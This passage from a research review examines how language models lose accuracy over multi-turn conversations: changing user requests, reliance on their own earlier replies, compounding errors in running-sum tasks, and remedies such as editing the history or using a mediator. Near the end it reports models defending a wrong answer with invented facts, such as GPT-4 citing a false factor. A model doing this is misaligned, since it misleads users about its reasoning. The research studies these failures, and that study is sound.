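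| Rejected change | 31.46 | 39.13 | 38.57 |
| Average | 40.31 | 47.39 | 51.12 |

Self-distillation raised the average score by 10.81 points. It helped most in conversations where the user never proposed a change and least after a rejected proposal, where it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The gap in scores between uninterrupted conversations and those with a rejected proposal grew from 14.6 to 20.9 points. Qwen3-8B's maths score after a rejection fell from 38% to 23%.

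The training therefore seems to have taught the models mainly to handle split tasks, and only partly to ignore requirements the user had dropped. The gain was largest in software commands, at 21.46 points, but some of that gain may come from learning to put every call in the last reply. The evidence for the method is stronger for accepted changes, where it beat ordinary fine-tuning by almost 8 points.

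### Replacing a detail or switching to another task

Tack and colleagues took an existing problem as what the user wants by the end of the conversation, then invented earlier messages that could have led to it. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask the model to book a table. Because the conversation ends with the original problem, the original automatic check still works.

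The study covers nine models and four kinds of task, including searches that require many steps and the repair of faults in real software. These are GPT-5.5's results in percent. Each kind of change happens twice in a conversation, so the last row has six changes:

| What happens | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
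| User adds details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| User replaces details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| User switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Replacing a detail did little harm, which fits the Intent-Eval result that an accepted change did little extra harm. Switching tasks was the hardest change in maths and database queries, perhaps because the model has to abandon the old goal but keep some of its details. In search, GPT-5.5 did worst when the user only added details. There were only 100 search tasks and 50 software tasks, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

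GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved between 56% and 84% of the software tasks when each task came in one message, but none after six changes. Some of these failures had little to do with misunderstanding the user. Tack and colleagues found that several agents, including GPT-5.1, ran out of the 100 actions allowed per message, most of which they used to read and search files. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200, solved 76% in both settings.

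After each message in the maths conversations, the researchers also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, which is a fairly direct test of its working state. It was right 96% to 98% of the time when the user had replaced details, but only 82% of the time after two switches. The question may have prompted the model to review the conversation, so its working state could be worse when nobody asks.

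A conversation can lower a model's score even when every message restates what the user wants. Restating the current task and all the details so far raised GPT-5.5's database score after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the whole task came in one message.

### Longer conversations and conditions for acting

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark from Tencent and Peking University. Its conversations run from 12 to 76 turns and include a lot of unrelated chat. Its 209 tasks cover six abilities, such as remembering a passing remark or working out what "it" refers to. The best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses and scored 77.2% with credit for partly correct responses.

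One group of tasks tests whether a model can keep track of values that change repeatedly. In one task, a user pricing a software subscription lowers the monthly fee from 99 to 79, raises it to 129 and then returns it to 99. The user also changes the annual discount several times and considers and rejects two other offers. The annual price should use the latest values, a fee of 99 and a discount factor of 0.85, which give 99 × 12 × 0.85 = 1,009.80. A model that still uses 129 would get 1,315.80.

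The user ends by asking for the complete final pricing, so scoring only the last reply is fair. With partial credit, scores on these tasks ranged from 19.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 90.0% for Grok 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8%, although it was among the best at remembering passing remarks. It sometimes repeated old prices from its own earlier replies.

Another group tests whether a model waits until the user's conditions for acting are met. In one conversation, a user at a drug company says no batch should go into quarantine without a formal trigger, such as a signed order from the head of quality or a failed laboratory test. Later messages mention only a temperature screenshot, an unsigned draft and other informal worries. The user then says a manager wants a list of quarantine actions, responsible staff and customer notices for each batch. The model should report what is known and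 which conditions are still unmet, without drawing up a plan that someone could carry out.

All configurations scored between 49.8% and 64.8% on these tasks. Reasoning helped less here than with the other abilities. It raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 14.0 points overall but by only 2.6 on these tasks. Ye and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from acting too soon, and they recommend training that rewards useful restraint.

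The low scores don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. The right response is also somewhat debatable, since a user who asks for a list of actions after setting strict conditions might be making an exception. In the quarantine example, though, the user had repeated the conditions several times and just pointed out that no formal trigger existed. A model that was unsure could have asked whether the conditions still applied.

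## Removing or editing the model's earlier replies

If a model makes mistakes because it relies on its own earlier guesses, deleting those guesses should help. To test this, researchers take a finished conversation, change only the model's replies, and have the model answer the last message again. Any difference in the result then comes from the edited replies or from chance.

### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

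Li and colleagues ran such a test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026. They first gave five models the six tasks from Laban and Hayashi's experiment, both in one message and split across several. They scored only the last reply, from 0 to 1, and weighted the tasks equally. Splitting the tasks lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for the open model Qwen3-14B.

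They then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write a new last reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027. The average gap is 0.186, so removing the model's own words recovered only about 15% of it. The gain and the gap can be compared because both use scores from 0 to 1, give models and tasks equal weight, and come from nearly the same conversations.

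The average combines large effects in opposite directions. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, which means the other four models gained about 0.07 on average, or 40% of their gap. Scores rose by 0.223 for software commands but fell by 0.133 for programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained a draft the model could have revised. Without software commands, the average effect would be about −0.01. Part of the gain in commands may come from scoring only the last reply.

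The placeholder can also do harm. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about videos. Replacing the models' earlier replies with "Noted." improved the results of four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B copied "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions.

Four of the six tasks in the "Acknowledged" experiment have answers that are either right or wrong. In those tasks, replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened in any rerun. To measure the role of chance, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and also reran the last reply with the history unchanged. The "Acknowledged" version scored 0.358 higher than this plain rerun. Chance can't explain the gain,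 though the gain is so large partly because they had selected bad conversations.

Replacing the replies also shortens the history, which might itself help. To test this, the researchers replaced the replies in 264 conversations with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. The gains were 0.069 and 0.068 respectively, so the benefit came from removing what the replies said, and apparently not from shortening the history. Both gains are larger than 0.027 because this subset has a different mix of conversations.

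### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing every reply removes the useful ones along with the harmful ones. Li and colleagues therefore selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the complete request. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score.

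That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each conversation had about six edits and so about six chances to improve. If every rerun had a 15% chance of succeeding by luck, 62% of conversations would have at least one success in six independent reruns (1 − 0.85⁶). As a control, the researchers also reran each of the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations from the point of each edit with the original reply in place. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average. Of the 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

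These results show that a model's own replies cause some failures, but they don't provide a simple rule for finding the harmful ones. Across the 237 conversations, 31.5% of the edits helped and 10.8% hurt, and a reply's effect was almost unrelated to how close it was to the end. The researchers also looked for a signal in Qwen3-14B's internal activations that would identify harmful replies, but found none that worked for every kind of task.

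Replaying the user's messages also differs from a real conversation, because a user who had received a different reply might have written something else, such as a correction or an answer to the model's question.

### Real conversations with less history

The benchmark conversations each have a single goal, but real users often change the subject. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages given either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which answer was better, and one of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

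| What the model saw besides the current message | Models whose answers were about as good or better |
|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, without the replies | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

The one-sentence summaries and the last exchange each used only about an eighth of the context. "About as good" is a fairly loose standard here, because the full history could still win a modestly larger share of comparisons. Still, most of the text in these conversations evidently added little.

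One reason is that many messages don't depend on the earlier conversation. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained, such as a request to outline an imaginary film by another director. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier reply, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example". A model can often follow this feedback by starting again from the user's original request. The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving specific feedback.

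Some messages make no sense without the model's earlier replies. In one conversation, the user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working." Only the model's reply shows what the second reference was. Removing all replies lowered the quality of GPT-5.2's answers to follow-up messages, but made little difference when the user asked for something new. Even for a follow-up, the model may need only the reply the user is referring to.

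Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide, for each message, whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its input. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of the performance it had with the full history and used 87% of the tokens. Summaries saved many more tokens.

### Errors carried forward

Mistakes in earlier replies can also carry over into later ones. In one of the split maths problems, John has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. He therefore has 64 usable feet, which make 16 logs and 80 planks, and he earns $96.

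When Qwen3-4B had only the tree's height, it assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It then used this volume in every later step, arrived at 16.3 logs and answered $97.80. The invented diameter would have cancelled out in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors remained. Without its earlier replies, the model answered $96.

GPT-5.2 made a different mistake in a problem about a party. Four students each drank 1.5 quarts of tea, 16 others each drank 2 quarts, and 10 quarts were left, so the party started with 6 + 32 + 10 = 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. GPT-5.2 first answered using only the four students. When the user mentioned the other 16, it recalculated with only those 16 and answered 10.5 gallons. Without its earlier replies in the conversation, it added up both groups correctly.

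Factual errors can persist in the same way. In a conversation about novels with child narrators, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar*, whose narrator is a college student. It repeated the mistake when the user asked for a new abstract based on a text that didn't mention the book.

Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for such problems in 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 14.3% of them. The researchers then took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same length. None of the new answers had the problem. This evidence is limited because the passages contained no relevant mistakes for the model to repeat. The experiment mainly rules out the possibility that any long text would have produced the same errors.

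### Condensing the history

A chat product can't delete every reply, since some follow-up messages depend on them. *MT-OSC* instead uses a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, which runs in the background after every four exchanges and condenses the older history into one user message and one reply. The second model's instructions include examples of when to keep the user's text word for word, combine details or drop irrelevant messages.

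In ten-exchange conversations, this method shortened the history by up to 72%. Accuracy was 84.8% on split maths problems, compared with 83.5% with the full history, and 86.8% on software commands, compared with 81.1%. Across all ten datasets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant. On the database tasks, accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though few conversations were long enough to condense and the average history shrank by only one token, which suggests how much chance may affect the results. The evidence that the method saves tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents mistakes.

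Condensing can also lose information that the model needs. A simple rule skips condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the model's replies overlap heavily. Without this rule, the score for describing tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Ordinary summaries did worse than this method, often because they left out the user's instructions. Huang and colleagues avoided that problem by shortening only the model's replies and keeping every user message intact.

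### Clinging to old reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, propose that models tend to continue their earlier reasoning even after the user gives them reason to abandon it. They call this contextual inertia. To measure it, they collected failed conversations about problems the model usually solved in one message, and had GPT-4o identify the cause of each failure. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to a new mistake in the last reply.

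This is much higher than the 15% of the gap that models recovered with "Acknowledged", but the figures measure different things. GPT-4o judged which reply first contained an error, which doesn't show that the model would have succeeded without that reply. A model that misunderstood the request might make the same mistake again.

The researchers also compared each model's last reply with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and about as similar when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. This fits the idea that models reuse their earlier reasoning without checking it. However, some similarity is natural when each message adds one detail to the same problem.

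Their remedy is reinforcement learning that uses the model's own single-message ability as a guide, or "anchor". The training selects conversations in which the model does worse than it does with the complete request. It generates several possible last replies and scores each one as follows:

R = V + S / G

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of replies in the group. S measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply after reading the complete request in one message:

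S = [P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

Here x is the complete request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply. The exponent 1/n turns the product into an average, so that length alone doesn't lower a reply's score. In the snowball problem, a model might adjust its old answer of 3 hours by adding time for the snowballs that melted. It would be unlikely to write this if it had read the whole problem at once, so the reply would get a low S. Dividing by G keeps this part of the score small compared with the point for a correct answer.

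The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on split maths problems, split programming tasks, and maths problems in which the user corrects wrong numbers:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

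The anchor helped every model, but most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and doesn't depend on any theory of why models fail. The training used only maths, yet Qwen3-4B's accuracy on split programming tasks rose from 37.0% to 55.2%. Unlike training that rewards abstention, the method also applies when the model has already given an answer and the user corrects the facts it was based on.

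The best evidence that the training reduced inertia is that the last reply became less similar to the previous one in conversations that the original model had got wrong, but remained similar in those it had got right. The models had apparently become more selective about which earlier reasoning they reused.

### Misreading what the user wants

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* offers a different explanation. A user who adds a detail without commenting on the model's last answer may be rejecting that answer, but the model may treat the lack of comment as approval. According to the paper, the model then fills the gaps with what a typical user would want and competently solves a different problem from the one the user has.

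The proposed remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant sees only the rewritten version. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and complete requests for the same tasks. These are the average scores on maths, programming, database queries and software commands:

| Model | One message | Separate messages | With mediator |
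|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model. (The paper gives GPT-5.2 an average of 92.7 for one message, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. This hardly changes the result.) Two ways of preserving information helped much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with Mem0, which stores facts and retrieves them later. Forgetting therefore seems to explain little of the loss.

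The experiment doesn't show that the problem is misunderstood intent, as the paper concludes, because the mediator removes the assistant's earlier replies as well as clarifying the request. One of its sample rules is to ignore those replies when rewriting the request. The mediator would help just as much if the problem were that the model kept relying on its old reasoning. The largest gains, of 40 to 46 points, were in software commands, where a complete request also makes it easier for the model to put every command in its last reply.

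The paper's theoretical argument is that a larger model can't solve the problem because users leave out information that no model could recover. This applies better to real users who never mention an important requirement than to this benchmark, where the user has supplied every necessary detail by the last message and the mediator can often reconstruct the request from those details.

### Removing replies or repeating the request

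If models keep relying on their old reasoning, removing their replies should help even when the user's details remain scattered. If they misread the request, stating it clearly should help even when the old replies remain. Suresh and colleagues tried both changes in conversations where the user asked about an object or moment in a video and gave one clue per message. The model had access to the video throughout, so it could check an early guess against it.

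Across 18 models, accuracy with all the clues in a single list was 97.0% of what it was when they came in an ordinary paragraph. With one clue per message, it was 75.2%. The next table shows accuracy in percent for four models on a subset of 3,218 questions:

| Model | One message | Separate messages | Earlier replies removed | Full request repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 31.3 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
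| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1 | 44.5 | 49.7 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 49.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 48.1 |

Removing the replies recovered between 25% and 75% of the loss, and repeating the request recovered between 22% and 87%. Each remedy worked better for two of the four models. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right, and their importance depends on the model. The comparison is imperfect because a repeated request may also signal that the earlier answers were wrong.

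In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o did worse when a full list of requirements came at the end of the conversation than when the same list came at the start. This is also evidence that misreading the user's intent is not the whole explanation.

Suresh and colleagues also tested the influence of earlier replies by replacing them all with the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, but by only 2.2 for GPT-4.1. The user's messages were unchanged, so the wording of the request can't explain the drop. GPT-4.1's small loss is notable because a wrong answer repeated in every reply is a stronger influence than most natural mistakes.

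In another test, the researchers greyed out the video frames that showed the evidence and compared the result with greying out the same number of other frames. When the whole request came in one message, hiding the evidence lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than hiding other frames. The difference was only 5.7 points in conversations that kept the models' earlier replies, and it rose to 13.7 when the researchers removed those replies. The models had apparently relied on what they had already written instead of looking at the video again. This can work if the earlier reply described the video correctly, but it makes an early mistake harder to correct.

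## Keeping a running total over many turns

When a long conversation goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the user, lacked knowledge, planned badly or made a simple mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires neither knowledge nor planning. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The user then sends one word per turn, and the model replies with the sum of the numbers for all the words so far.

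These three turns use words and numbers from the study, with an invented slip in the second turn:

| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct total | Model's total | Model's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | right |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 59 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −5 | right |

The total in the third turn is wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from the 59 it had written before. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two measures. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Neither measure gives credit for correcting an earlier mistake. If the model noticed its mistake and wrote −7 in the third turn, that would, strictly speaking, be a wrong update under turn accuracy, and the run would already have failed under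 task accuracy.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The models could look up a word's number or add two numbers almost perfectly over long conversations. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number.

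### How small error rates limit long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length H at which it still succeeds with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set to 0.5, meaning a 50% chance of success, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step can complete 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point, and the apparent smallness of that gain is the illusion in the paper's title.

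A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most work. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 22 steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent's failure rate is constant and it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

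### Why the formula is only a baseline

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened before. In the running-sum task, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even though each update was as simple as the first.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that even the length of the remaining task can affect accuracy on earlier steps. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning, had to calculate a chain of values, at each step multiplying the previous value by one listed number and adding another. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed, although the first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the difference for this model.

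Data on completed tasks can also give a false impression of how the failure rate changes. Ord later concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, but Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose half of the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 10% chance. Each task's failure rate stays constant, but the average falls from 5.5% to about 1.5% after half an hour because most of the hard tasks have failed by then.

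The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how much correction could help. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error. The example shows that catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

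### Planting errors in the history

Errors often follow other errors, but this doesn't prove that one causes the next. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The edits that failed may have been harder to get right.

In the running-sum task, later turns are no harder than earlier ones, but the history gets longer and contains more mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply is correct, the drop is due to the longer history. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the errors. A wrong earlier total doesn't make the next update harder, since subtracting 64 from 59 is no harder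 than subtracting it from 57.

Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, which is the self-conditioning effect.

Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were no better at handling errors in the history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three very large open models, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but without reasoning they also got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

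Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how models learn to continue text. Correct examples in a prompt tend to make a model's answers more accurate, and a record full of wrong sums may likewise lead it to produce more wrong sums. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, so size alone probably wouldn't help.

The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect because the researchers set the error rate themselves, although planted errors may affect a model differently from its own errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used a similar method for long factual answers and also found that length and earlier errors have separate effects.

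The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording a shopping search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent might also do this because it can't generate a better strategy, so these percentages are only rough impressions.

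### Does reasoning protect a model?

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have this effect.

The researchers propose two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models thought about each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals. A model that ignores those totals has to add up all the words again, which it can do here because the words are still in the conversation. The protection may therefore come partly from calculating a new total each turn instead of updating the previous one.

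The paper's statement that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning is too general. Reasoning models did no better than others when Laban and Hayashi gave them a task in pieces. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that a wrong solution in the prompt can mislead reasoning models even when they are told to check it first. On ten hard problems from a 2024 maths competition, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 41.3%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those problems, but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 problems from the 2025 competition. In a further test, open models did worse on most benchmarks even when told outright that the solution was wrong.

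The two results are compatible. An old total is only a number, which a model can ignore if it adds up the words again. A wrong solution contains reasoning about the problem, and Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new solutions were similar in structure to the wrong ones.

Removing old reasoning can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, calculate MD5, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a 32-character code. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right (62%). If each step were 99% accurate, the compounding formula would predict that 14% of runs would be correct. But another 71 runs with that provider produced no code because the model got stuck in a loop,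 the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run.

The model succeeded far less often when the software removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation history. Putting the same text in the visible replies didn't help, so this model seems to need its reasoning in the usual place. Whether old reasoning helps or hurts may therefore depend on the model and the task.

### The longest sums

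In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single message and searched for the largest number that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. These are the results from 2025, with reasoning:

| Model | Words in one message |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The lengths are measured in steps within one reply, not turns, so they don't show how well these models resist errors in a long conversation. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. That difference would be hard to detect by testing single steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words.

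All four companies have released stronger models since. Researchers have also completed far longer tasks by dividing the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves. Each agent handled only one move. The system discarded suspicious replies and accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes. A single model that got each move right 99.9999% of the time would have about a 35% chance of completing that many moves without a mistake.

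Voting helped much less in the running-sum task. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among several replies from Gemma 3 12B at each turn, accuracy improved only slightly, possibly because all the replies were based on the same faulty history and could easily share a mistake.

### Checking the total or forgetting the past

Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their last total at every turn and, if necessary, add everything up again before processing the new word. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks were so long that the models soon reached the limit of how much text they could take in, and accuracy then collapsed. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

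Checking a running total is harder than updating it. At turn 80, an update requires one lookup and one addition, while a full check requires 80 lookups and a sum of 80 numbers.

The researchers showed Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, and it kept an accurate total for longer as they showed it fewer. With fewer old mistakes in its context, the model had less of a faulty pattern to continue.

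The running sum suits this method well because each new total depends only on the last total, the new word and the list of numbers. In most conversations, a reply can also depend on older messages. In the earlier example of the team dinner, a short window could drop the message about the two vegetarians before the model writes to the restaurant.

A model with a short window also can't correct a total that is already wrong. If it sees only its last reply, 59, it can continue correctly from there but can't tell that the total should have been 57. The same is true of what *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, where the model sees only the current state of a puzzle and makes one move. This keeps old mistakes from influencing the model's reasoning, but it also removes the evidence that would reveal them.

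### Counting, processing and recognising repeats

A single accuracy figure can hide which part of a task is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a study from October 2026, scored three parts separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to do the following:

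- count the records so far
- copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers
- say so if the code had already appeared, between 5 and 300 records earlier

In 20 runs on each of two computers, the model never lost count. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed fairly steady, at about 0.4% per step on the first computer. The model got worse at recognising repeats. On the first computer, among runs without an earlier mistake of this kind, the error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

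The later errors were mostly of two kinds. The model missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only occur late in a run. It also reported new codes as repeats 39 times in 3,740 opportunities in the second half, compared with once in 3,860 in the first. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. The longer history therefore seems to have made some judgements harder and barely affected others.

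The perfect count is consistent with the results for the running sum, because adding one to the number in the last reply is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it.

Even so, when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both computers, though its copying and adding did not clearly get worse. A block listing the codes that had already appeared reduced the errors in recognising repeats, but it also made the model lose count in every run. A product that adds notes or search results to each message could therefore improve one ability and damage another, and an overall score might not show it.

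To see how the model kept count, Serval changed the number in one of the model's replies to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning, because the model still added one correctly each time. The one wrong number made every later count wrong, just as the 59 in the running sum made the next total wrong.

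When the software stated the last correct count before every message, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. With the irrelevant text present throughout 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without these reminders and in none with them. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminders, it lost count in 19 runs.

A single reminder was less reliable. In 15 runs, Serval gave one just after the model's first mistake. In eight of those runs, the model returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but it later lost the count in four of the eight.

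The study covers one simple task and mainly one small model, and the model had instructions to carry the count forward. The reminders also came from software that already had the right answer. An ordinary program can supply the right answer for a count or a sum, but supplying it for what a user wants is much harder because the software would first have to interpret the conversation correctly.

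## One invented fact leading to another

A false statement can lead to more errors when a model invents further facts to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*.

### A wrong answer and its justification

Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer in the other two sets was always no. To justify a wrong answer, a model therefore had to make up a factor, a flight or a fact about a senator.

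When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. The product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No". These questions take several steps to work out, but a model that answers first produces that word before writing out any of the steps. The word stays in the text, and the model tends to continue with an explanation that fits it. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

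The researchers took the false claims from these explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. A model may get the first word wrong because it hasn't worked out the answer yet, but ignorance doesn't explain why it then gives a false factor that it rejects when asked separately. This suggests that the model was committed to its first answer.

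The check included only false claims, so a model that tended to say no would also have done well on it. But that tendency can't explain the mistakes about senators and flights, where the models wrongly answered yes.

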